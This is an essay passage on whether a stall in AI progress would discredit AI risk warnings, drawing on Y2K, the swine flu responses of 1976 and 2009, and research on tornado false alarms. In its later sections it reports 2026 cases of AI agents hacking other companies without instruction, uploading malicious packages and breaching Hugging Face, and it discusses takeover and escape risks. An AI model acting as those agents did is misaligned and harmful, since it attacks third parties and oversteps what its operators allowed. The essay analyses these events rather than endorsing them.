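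The year 2000 problem allows a rough comparison between countries that spent more and less on preparing for it. Staff of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that most analysts thought the United States had spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia, though some believed that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much. If neglected computers were as dangerous as people had feared, the countries that spent little should have had much more trouble. They had fewer problems than the committee had predicted, which the committee called "somewhat surprising".

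The committee offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries' power grids and telephone networks depended on computers. Many countries had also done a lot of repair work in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier, though some had only postponed the problem by setting their clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their facilities abroad and pressed host countries to do the same. Finally, countries that were too late for repairs had put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.

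The first of these explanations weakens the comparison, since a country with few computers has little to repair. The late repairs and the standby crews suggest that the danger was real in those countries, but that they could deal with it for much less than Americans had spent. This was partly because Americans had already paid to develop the tools, so the United States could not have waited and copied in the same way. A large part of the $100 billion was probably unneeded, but the evidence doesn't show how large.

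The countries that spent little also had more incidents than they appeared to. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to Deseret News, Bennett told the Senate that people abroad were embarrassed about their failures and did not talk about them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which ran the website, described a "uniquely successful experience in international cooperation", but it was assessing its own work.

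### Swine flu in 1976

The American swine flu program is the clearest false alarm of the three. In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, one of the program's official reviewers, told WNYC Studios that the Centers for Disease Control found a swine flu virus of the type that scientists then linked to the pandemic of 1918 and 1919. That pandemic had killed about 675,000 Americans. No one had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), so few people under 50 were likely to be immune.

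President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would try to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began in October. More than 40 million people, a little under a fifth of the population, got a shot before officials stopped the program in December because of a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them. Later studies put the added risk at around one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 400 cases. The government paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

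The swine flu never reappeared, and it caused no epidemic anywhere. The vaccine cannot explain this, because four out of five Americans never received it and no other country vaccinated on that scale.

Joseph Califano, the incoming health secretary, asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt, who studied the presidency, and Fineberg, a public health specialist, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) found no villains. They blamed experts who were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and officials who were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Most of all, they criticized the government for deciding more than it had to. In March 1976 it needed to decide whether to manufacture a vaccine, since that takes months, but it could have waited until the disease had spread to decide whether to inject people. Russell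 Alexander, a member of the government's expert committee on vaccines, had suggested a stockpile, but the committee never examined the option properly.

The reviewers also wanted officials to set out in advance what evidence would change their minds. The book's *Reflections* chapter takes up the main recommendation that Congress's auditors made in June 1977, which was that the department set points at which it would formally reassess any program based on very limited scientific data. The 1976 program had no such points, and no one had to justify continuing it as months passed without a new case of swine flu.

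The damage to trust began during the program. The publisher's summary of Neustadt and Fineberg describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". Stopping the program also harmed people at high risk. The health department had combined the swine flu vaccine with their vaccine against an ordinary strain, so it held back both. Califano wrote in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg that, less than two weeks into the job, he had to decide whether to release the remaining stocks.

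When a new swine flu appeared in 2009, a commentator in Government Executive cited 1976 to warn against giving the public an unneeded and possibly harmful treatment. But officials had also learned from the review, and the American government ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it.

### The pandemic of 2009

The 2009 virus did spread around the world, but it was much milder than governments had prepared for. Mexico and the United States confirmed cases on 23 April and Britain found its first two on 27 April, according to the official British review, Hine (2010), *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. The worst case in the British government's existing plan was 750,000 additional deaths. After the virus arrived, the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, warned that as many as 65,000 people could die.

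Swine flu killed 457 people in Britain. The country had spent £654 million preparing for a flu pandemic and spent another £587 million responding to this one, a total of £1.24 billion, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. Drugs accounted for £1.01 billion of that, and masks, respirators and similar items for £115 million. The government had planned to buy 132 million doses of vaccine, two for everyone in the country. The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response* explains that officials were already committed when they learned the virus was mild, because a supply contract had no break clause. England alone was left with more than 20 million unused doses.

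Williams (2010) reported in Public Finance that Hine called the response "proportionate and effective" and defended its cost by citing the lives it might have saved. A rough calculation supports her. British transport officials at the time valued preventing one road death at about £1.6 million, so by that measure the £1.24 billion was worth spending if it prevented about 775 deaths. If the precautions could have prevented a tenth of the 65,000 deaths that Donaldson feared, a 12% chance of that death toll would have justified them. The tenth is a guess, but nobody could have ruled out a 12% chance in early summer.

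This is a weaker justification for the unused vaccine. A break clause would have let the government keep the protection while the danger was uncertain and stop paying once the danger was known. Hine's *Independent review into the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic* made 28 recommendations, including several meant to make a future response more proportionate.

The precautions were probably responsible for only a small part of the difference between 65,000 deaths and 457, because Britain's first large wave of infections peaked in July and vaccination did not begin until October. UPI (2010) reported that the review credited both the quick response and the mildness of the disease, but mildness must account for most of the difference.

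Some doctors thought governments had kept following plans written for a deadlier virus. Inside Story quotes two Canadians, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who blamed the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They said the organization had dropped severe illness from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared, and that the virus met only the new definition. Keeping frontier safeguards through a stall would be similar.

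Hine worried that a mild pandemic would make people complacent, much as people forget the difficulty of childbirth once it is over. Britain kept preparing for influenza, and the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its planners still took warnings seriously, but they focused too much on the old one.

France provides better evidence of a loss. It ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 but vaccinated only about 6 million people, and the health minister was mocked for overreacting. The state stored more than a billion masks around that time, but had only about 100 million surgical masks when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Tight budgets, expired stock and a new policy that made employers buy their own masks all contributed, so no one can say how much of the decline was due to the embarrassment of 2009. Critics accused the World Health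 Organization of exaggerating in 2009 and of declaring the Ebola emergency too late in 2014, and observers have linked the two. But it had other reasons to hesitate over Ebola, including the economic harm a declaration might do to the affected countries.

### Measuring the response to false alarms

Three cases can't show how often a false alarm reduces the response to the next warning. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect in the laboratory, and later work usually starts from his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. He concluded that every false alarm reduces a warning system's credibility.

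In some places, people have visibly stopped responding to warnings. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, the evacuation siren has repeatedly sounded by mistake. Each time, the mayor has driven to the evacuation site and waited for residents, but he told Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that nobody comes.

Forecasters measure the problem with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are not followed by the event warned of:

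false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

If forecasters issue 20 tornado warnings in a year and tornadoes follow five of them, the false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%, which is close to the American average. The ratio doesn't count tornadoes that struck without a warning. If six tornadoes struck that year, the forecasters missed one. If they had warned only of the eight most threatening storms and caught four tornadoes, the ratio would have fallen to 50%, but they would have missed two.

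In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to control for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The national ratio fell over the period, which they estimated had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They did not observe whether anyone took shelter, so the link between false alarms and deaths is an inference.

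*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports phone interviews with 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, each held within about a month of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted on the warning. For every ten points on the ratio, the odds of taking some protective action fell by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter by about 39%. If 60% of people took some protective action in one county, about 55% would do so in an otherwise similar county with a ratio ten points higher. Only 11% of the phone numbers sampled produced an interview, and the sample had too many women, white people and people over 65. Trainor and colleagues urged readers to be cautious about the result.

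They also found that residents knew little about their county's false alarm record. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of these counties had false alarm ratios above 50%.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,160 people online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false. The real average was about 87%, and three in ten lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people had acted after a warning, but those who believed the share was higher were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 44% said they would be more critical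 of them. Their strongest feelings on learning that a warning was false were relief and gratitude.

In a laboratory experiment described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. There were 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Some received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms, and others received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false. The second group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse economic decisions, according to PR Newswire's article of the same title. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Lim and colleagues noted that cutting false alarms below the usual level did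 not make people noticeably more willing to follow advice.

### Why the studies disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the 2015 and 2019 results, because the ranges implied by the published errors don't quite overlap. In the 2015 study, a ten-point increase in the false alarm ratio lowered the odds of acting by an estimated 7% to 28%. In the 2019 surveys, the estimated effect was between a 6% fall and a 15% rise.

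Some studies used the actual false alarm ratio and others used what people believed it to be, and neither survey found that the two matched. A person can react to a history of false alarms without being able to say how many there were. People who take shelter also remember doing so for nothing, so those who take warnings most seriously may notice the most false alarms. That would explain why Lim and colleagues found that people who believed in more false alarms were more likely to act.

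The studies also measured action differently. Deaths and laboratory decisions don't depend on anyone's memory. Trainor and colleagues relied on what people told them, but asked within weeks. Lim and colleagues asked about storms that might have happened long before, and about how people expected to behave in future. Studies that measured real behavior more directly were generally more likely to find an effect. But some surveys of trust and intentions have also found a cry-wolf effect, and some studies of hurricane evacuation have found none. Work published since 2020 still describes the evidence as mixed.

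It may also matter whether people understand why a warning was wrong. In the 2015 interviews, 41% described a false alarm as a sensible forecast that didn't come true, 35% described it as a warning forecasters shouldn't have given, and a few accused forecasters of lying. The National Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false or why. None of the four studies tested whether an explanation helps. The nearest evidence is from the salting experiment, where people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. A forecast of a 30% chance of ice isn't wrong just because no ice forms.

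False alarms probably reduce the response to later warnings a little, but other things clearly matter more. In the 2019 surveys, the false alarm measures, together with age, income and other personal details, explained less than a fifth of the differences in who acted. A town like Carnation, where the same people have heard repeated false alarms from the same siren, is probably an extreme case.

### How far the cases resemble frontier AI

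Commentators already group fears about AI with earlier predictions that failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), for example, compares them to fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion. The comparison is loose, because the episodes differ in ways that affect how much anyone can learn from them.

| | Year 2000 | 1976 | 2009 | Tornado warnings | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
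| When people learned the outcome | On a known date | Within a year | Within months | Usually within an hour | Perhaps not for years |
| Enough warnings to calculate a ratio | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with people who took no precautions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, through open-weight models |
| Visible harm from the precaution itself | Little | Paralysis and some deaths | Little | Little | Mostly delay and refusals |

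The tornado research is the most precise but the least applicable to AI. Residents of a tornado-prone county may get several warnings a year and learn the same day whether each was right. Calculating a false alarm ratio also requires a defined event and a deadline. Most warnings about AI have neither, so a warning's author can still call it unresolved after ten years, even if critics counted it as false after two.

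Experts in 1976 were in a position closer to that of AI experts now, with a few data points, an alarming precedent and no way to calculate the odds. Capability thresholds resemble the stockpile Alexander suggested, because protections are used only once there is evidence of danger, while compute thresholds are more like vaccinating everybody.

With AI, as with the year 2000 problem, it is hard to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. If ten years of filters, access limits and monitoring passed without a catastrophe, supporters and critics could each claim to have been right. Open-weight models would provide a comparison, as Italy and Russia did in 2000. Once open-weight models had caught up with the best closed ones, several quiet years would be fairly strong evidence that the models' abilities were less dangerous than people had feared. Those years would provide no evidence about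 the risk of an AI system escaping from its own developer, because the companies with the largest research operations would all still be guarding against that.

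## Would a stall discredit later warnings about AI?

How much a stall would discredit later warnings about AI would depend on who gave the earlier ones and what they claimed. Some warnings are forecasts for a particular year, and others describe a break-in that has already happened. The only test so far was a small one in August 2025, when White House advisers said that the most alarming predictions had failed.

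### Warnings from 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a passable news article, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release, though OpenAI's announcement did not predict a catastrophe.

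In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no lab stopped. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text gave a date for a disaster, but critics have treated both as failed predictions because the labs kept training stronger models and no disaster followed.

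Some proposals from 2023 do look misjudged. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted strict duties for models trained with as little as 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in today's state laws. Meta had already released a model trained with more than that for anyone to download. People who see strict rules for a harmless model may reasonably conclude that someone thought it was dangerous, even though a low threshold isn't a forecast of harm.

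Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of raising false alarms seldom quote a dated prediction that failed, and few such predictions exist. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

The biggest disappointment, GPT-5's release in August 2025, came from OpenAI's own promises. Before the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. Users got a faulty system for choosing between models, tight usage limits and a personality many of them disliked. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a large jump, and that it fell exactly on METR's trend for the length of tasks AI can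 complete. The article warned that policymakers might miss this and become complacent.

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant forecasts that one model would start improving itself and leave every competitor behind. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) lists his reasons. The leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept overtaking one another, and open models offered most of the ability at a fraction of the cost. People also still had to prompt the models and check their work.

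None of these reasons implies that progress had stopped, and Sacks did not claim that it had. In his post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he acknowledged "strong improvement". He also cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent general AI "effectively proven wrong". That was premature, because the best-known dated forecast, *AI 2027*, placed its turning point in 2027, and one disappointing product in 2025 could not settle whether it was right.

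### Did the 2025 episode leave a mark?

The people Sacks was criticizing did not change their minds. For MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. He published the article's opening in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of them said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved: "Thank God we have more time."

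Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said experts used to think general AI was many decades away, but most now expected it within 20 years. She thought that even if it took 30 years, many people would have reason to work on the problem now. Her argument is a good answer to a delay of a year or two, but it would be less convincing after a ten-year stall, because experts might have lengthened their forecasts again.

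Opinion polls show no sign that the episode reassured the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in June 2025, shortly before GPT-5 launched. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025, before the launch, to 55% in March 2026. That rise is too large to be chance, and it came before the agent break-ins of summer 2026.

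Trust in scientists also held steady. Pew found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in October 2024, and 77% a year later. But Pew asked about all scientists, not people who warn about AI. The Quinnipiac question covers everyday harm, so people worried about jobs or their children's schoolwork could have become more pessimistic while dismissing talk of superintelligence. If GPT-5 damaged the credibility of people who warn of catastrophe, these polls probably wouldn't show it.

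The effect on officials was modest and temporary. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after Sacks's post. Trump ordered a challenge to state AI laws that December, but his administration had already supported blocking them before GPT-5 came out, so the episode probably just gave it another argument. In June 2026, ten months after Sacks, his adviser, had declared the doomers wrong, Trump signed an order for officials to assess the most powerful new models, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The order allowed 30 days for security analysis before general release.

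The recovery was quick because the models kept improving. In a real stall, no new models would prove the advisers wrong, so warnings about AI would probably lose more credibility than they did in 2025.

### How 2026 changed the argument

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director of the United States who does not sell AI models, took the warning seriously in *Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI can hack nearly anything and we aren’t ready* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport was less impressed. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he reports that all eight existing models in one test could discover the same flaw, and that the security expert Bruce Schneier also concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find such flaws.

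Newport's objection weakens the claim that Mythos was special, but it makes the danger look more widespread. If eight other models could find the flaw, attackers already had access to that ability. In October, governments and companies shut down websites because of flaws that AI models had found in PHP.

By then people had also seen AI agents attack real systems without being told to. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its agents had hacked other companies, and Meta disclosed one. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code library. OpenAI confirmed its agents had been on RubyGems but called their actions "benign". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the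 way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted there would be another warning as clear.

The forecasts then became more urgent. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI, would be "happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones reported both remarks and noted that even most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years rather than a few months. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, which covers the American military, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

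Skeptics have made failed forecasts too. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, ran an argument that AI progress was "slowing, not accelerating", that *AI 2027* was marketing, and that regulating AI was therefore a mistake. Measurements from late 2026 contradict the claim of a slowdown. That autumn, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, reviewing the doubts Pinker had expressed since 2019 that models would become much more intelligent. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome errors in simple arithmetic, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander pointed out that GPT-4 could do it.

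Someone who predicts with every new generation of models that AI progress will stall will be right if it ever does, but deserves little more credit than a forecaster who predicts catastrophe every year.

### The debate over crying wolf

Soon after the extinction statement of 2023, some people who shared its concern worried about a backlash. They thought AI that could threaten everyone was probably more than ten years away. They feared that by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. The danger might be close by then, but political leaders who had been embarrassed once would be harder to persuade. They advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to avoid making enemies of researchers who study bias and other existing harms.

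Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings foolish. Some argued that this would be true even if research stagnated, because businesses and schools would still be adopting AI. Those worried about lost credibility answered that useful, apparently harmless products would make people more inclined to say that "doomers" had delayed something wonderful.

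Both sides could be partly right. In a stall, AI would keep changing workplaces, so people would still worry about jobs, but those who had warned of extinction would look increasingly mistaken. The Quinnipiac figures fit the prediction about jobs, but the prediction about extinction warnings is untested because there has been no stall.

Alexander defends early warnings in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* by imagining a doctor whose patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that someone who warns early about a dangerous threshold will always appear wrong until someone crosses it, so earlier safe doses are a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

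His argument depends on the dose increasing. A stall would be like the patient staying on 500 mg. After ten years without harm, the doctor should admit that 500 mg is probably safe. The warning about 1,000 mg would still be sound, but the patient would have spent ten years learning to ignore the doctor. If AI progress then resumed, a correct warning about new models would reach people whose trust was justified only for the old ones.

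Alexander also explains how quickly a listener should lose trust in a forecaster. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of disaster on each of three occasions and nothing happens, a listener who initially thought that estimate and a zero chance were equally likely to be right should still give the forecaster's estimate a 48.5% chance of being right. Trust should fall much faster when the forecaster gives high probabilities. If the forecaster had instead given 60% each year for three quiet years, the listener's confidence in that estimate would fall from 50% to 6%.

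Palladium compares AI with earlier predictions of doom without distinguishing very confident forecasts from cautious ones. But it does acknowledge that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

Other critics think the warnings have already done harm. Marcus argues that predictions of imminent general AI gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were essential to national survival. Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when general AI does arrive. Landau-Taylor (2025) had argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that activists who wanted to slow AI had only sped it up.

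The warnings plausibly attracted some money and political interest. But ChatGPT's popularity would have attracted a great deal anyway, and neither critic has measured the effect of the warnings. Keeping safeguards during a stall also would not cause this harm, because the race and the spending would already have happened.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that society is too hard on people who raise false alarms. She calculates that if losing a flock to a wolf is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, preventing one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. She thinks people should record and score forecasts, and stop mocking every warning that comes to nothing.

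The calculation assumes that the neighbors come running as readily for the hundredth alarm as for the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm reduces the response by a fixed fraction q, and that an alarm costs less when fewer people respond. If n false alarms come before the real wolf, the net benefit is

100(1 − q)^n − Σ (1 − q)^k, where the sum runs over alarms k = 0 to n.

The first term is the part of the flock that the remaining helpers save, and the second is the burden of all the alarms, including the real one. When q is zero, the two terms are equal at 99 false alarms, as Grace says. The table gives the largest number of false alarms that is still worthwhile for other values of q.

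| Fall in response after each false alarm | False alarms still worthwhile | Share of neighbors who come for the real wolf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100% |
| 1% | 68 | 50% |
| 5% | 34 | 17% |
| 10% | 22 | 10% |
| 20% | 13 | 5% |

Grace's main point holds even with a steep fall, because a dozen false alarms can be worthwhile when the harm is this large. But "worthwhile" here means only better than having no alarm. At a 5% fall, the village is about as well off after 34 false alarms as it would be with no alarm, and it still loses most of its sheep.

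A shepherd who waits for better evidence before warning might do better if people tire of false alarms. Suppose one shepherd raises 20 false alarms before every real wolf and never misses a wolf, while a more cautious one raises five and misses one wolf in four. If the response never falls, the first shepherd's net benefit is 79 and the second's is about 69. If the response falls by 5% after each false alarm, the first gets about 23 and the second about 53. So how often to warn depends heavily on how quickly people tire of warnings, and the research on tornado warnings suggests only that they tire slowly.

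The shepherd and the neighbors also have different interests. If a wolf attack would cost the shepherd 100 times as much as answering an alarm, but would cost a neighbor only ten times as much, it makes sense for the neighbor to stay home when fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Legislators and companies that bear the costs of AI safeguards may be in the neighbor's position, particularly if they think most of the harm would fall on other people or later generations.

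Keeping safeguards through a stall is more like one very long alarm than 34 short ones. The formula doesn't show whether ten years of precautions would tire people as much as one false alarm or as much as ten. A company also has to keep paying to comply with a law after it stops believing the warning, whereas in the fable the cost falls as people stop responding.

### Three kinds of warning

Current warnings about AI make three kinds of claim, and a stall would affect each differently.

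| Kind | Example from 2026 | What a stall would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Kokotajlo: an intelligence explosion in 2027 | Refute it, if progress stopped before the date |
| Conditional warning | Cotra: AI that emerged from a self-improvement loop could easily defeat humanity in a conflict | Leave it untested, because the condition would not be met |
| Report of past behavior | METR: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because the event has already happened |

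A stall would most discredit forecasts that gave dates, especially confident ones. If progress stopped in early 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast would be wrong. Christiano spoke of a reasonable chance. If he meant 20%, a listener who had thought that estimate and an estimate of zero equally likely to be right should still give his a 44% chance of being right after six quiet months. Many people would ignore the difference and say both were wrong.

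A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and noted that timelines would lengthen if labs or governments slowed development. He advised people to prepare for 2027 but also to have a plan in case nothing decisive happens that year. Advocates who followed this advice would lose less credibility in a stall, because they would already have said what they would do if the forecast failed.

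Conditional warnings are harder to judge. Cotra described what AI systems might do after improving themselves through a feedback loop, and if the loop never ran its course, that would not make her wrong about what would follow it. The same is true of most of the older literature, such as *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But a stall should lower the probability people give to a runaway loop. AI was already speeding up research in 2026, so if progress then stopped, that would suggest that help from AI is not enough to start one.

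During a stall, nobody could refute a warning that applies only if AI advances further, but that would not make the warning more credible. People who heard for ten years that something terrible might happen under conditions that never arose would probably stop listening. Some safety advocates would concede that they had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared by the mid-2030s.

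Reports of past behavior would be the most durable warnings, partly because people who otherwise disagree about AI can accept them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who thinks talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from companies' responsibilities, compares such incidents to a bridge collapse. She says people then ask who built the bridge so badly, not why it decided to fall. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) quotes her with approval in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*. Gebru would read METR's account of the breach as evidence of negligence, while Cotra reads it as a warning of takeover, but both would want the company to contain its agents. A safeguard based on this kind of report would need no forecast to justify it, whether or not progress had stalled.

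### Who would lose credibility?

The companies would probably lose the most credibility. People have long suspected them of using fear to advertise. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* called Altman's warnings "panic marketing". Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compared Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc." and offering to handle the village's wolf problem. He added that people who cite the fable tend to forget that the wolf eventually came.

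The suspicion grew when Anthropic, preparing to go public, warned investors that advanced AI might endanger humanity's existence. Yomoyomo suspects that the warning is a kind of sales talk, and that the company's call for slower development would also keep out later competitors. The critic Masayuki Hatta, whom yomoyomo quotes, points out that such a statement can protect a company against later lawsuits, so it doesn't prove that the company takes safety seriously.

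A stall would seem to confirm these suspicions, because the companies would have raised their money and the danger would not have appeared. They could partly defend themselves by pointing to warnings that had cost them revenue. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product it could have sold, which is better evidence of sincerity than a warning issued at the launch of a new model.

Independent scientists have less to gain from alarm. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. But the public doesn't always distinguish scientists from companies. In September 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists took this on trust because they assumed the people who build the technology know best. In the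 same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. If the public treats everyone who issues a warning as part of the AI industry, independent scientists could lose credibility along with the companies.

Evaluators such as METR are best placed to keep their credibility through a stall, because they mainly publish measurements. In August 2025 METR's chart showed that GPT-5 was on trend while many commentators were announcing a slowdown. If the chart went flat and METR promptly said so, people would have more reason to believe it when the chart rose again. METR's independence is open to question. It takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at the labs, and one author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project. The author declined, and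 METR's updated policy would now require someone in that position to step aside.

Governments have more authority than any of these groups when their warnings are specific. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency and two other American cyber offices issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies, including the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, issued their own. Both groups urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the situation to become clearer, but organizations can follow this advice and later check whether it was sound, which they can't do with a warning about superintelligence. The advice would also be hard to dismiss as one company's marketing.

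### How much of the loss comes from keeping the safeguards?

Much of the lost credibility would come from forecasts already made, such as Kokotajlo's and Christiano's. A stall would discredit these even if every company and government dropped its safeguards the next day. The counting rule includes only the additional loss from keeping unneeded safeguards. That loss would be small in the first year, when nobody could be sure that progress had stopped. It would grow as officials kept repeating that the danger was near, but it would be smaller if they had said in advance what evidence would lead them to drop a rule.

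Any dollar figure for this loss has to use invented numbers. Suppose progress resumes after a long stall, there is then a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a prompt response to warnings would halve the damage. If the earlier false alarm makes a prompt response 10 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is $500 million. If one fifth of that comes from keeping the safeguards and the rest from the failed forecasts, the safeguards' share is $100 million.

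That is slightly more than the $83 million that eight large developers would spend on audits and paperwork over ten years. The safeguards' share would be $10 million if the chance of disaster were 0.1%, and $1 billion if the chance were 10%. The polls and the false-alarm research cannot narrow that range, because it comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI would be once progress resumed.
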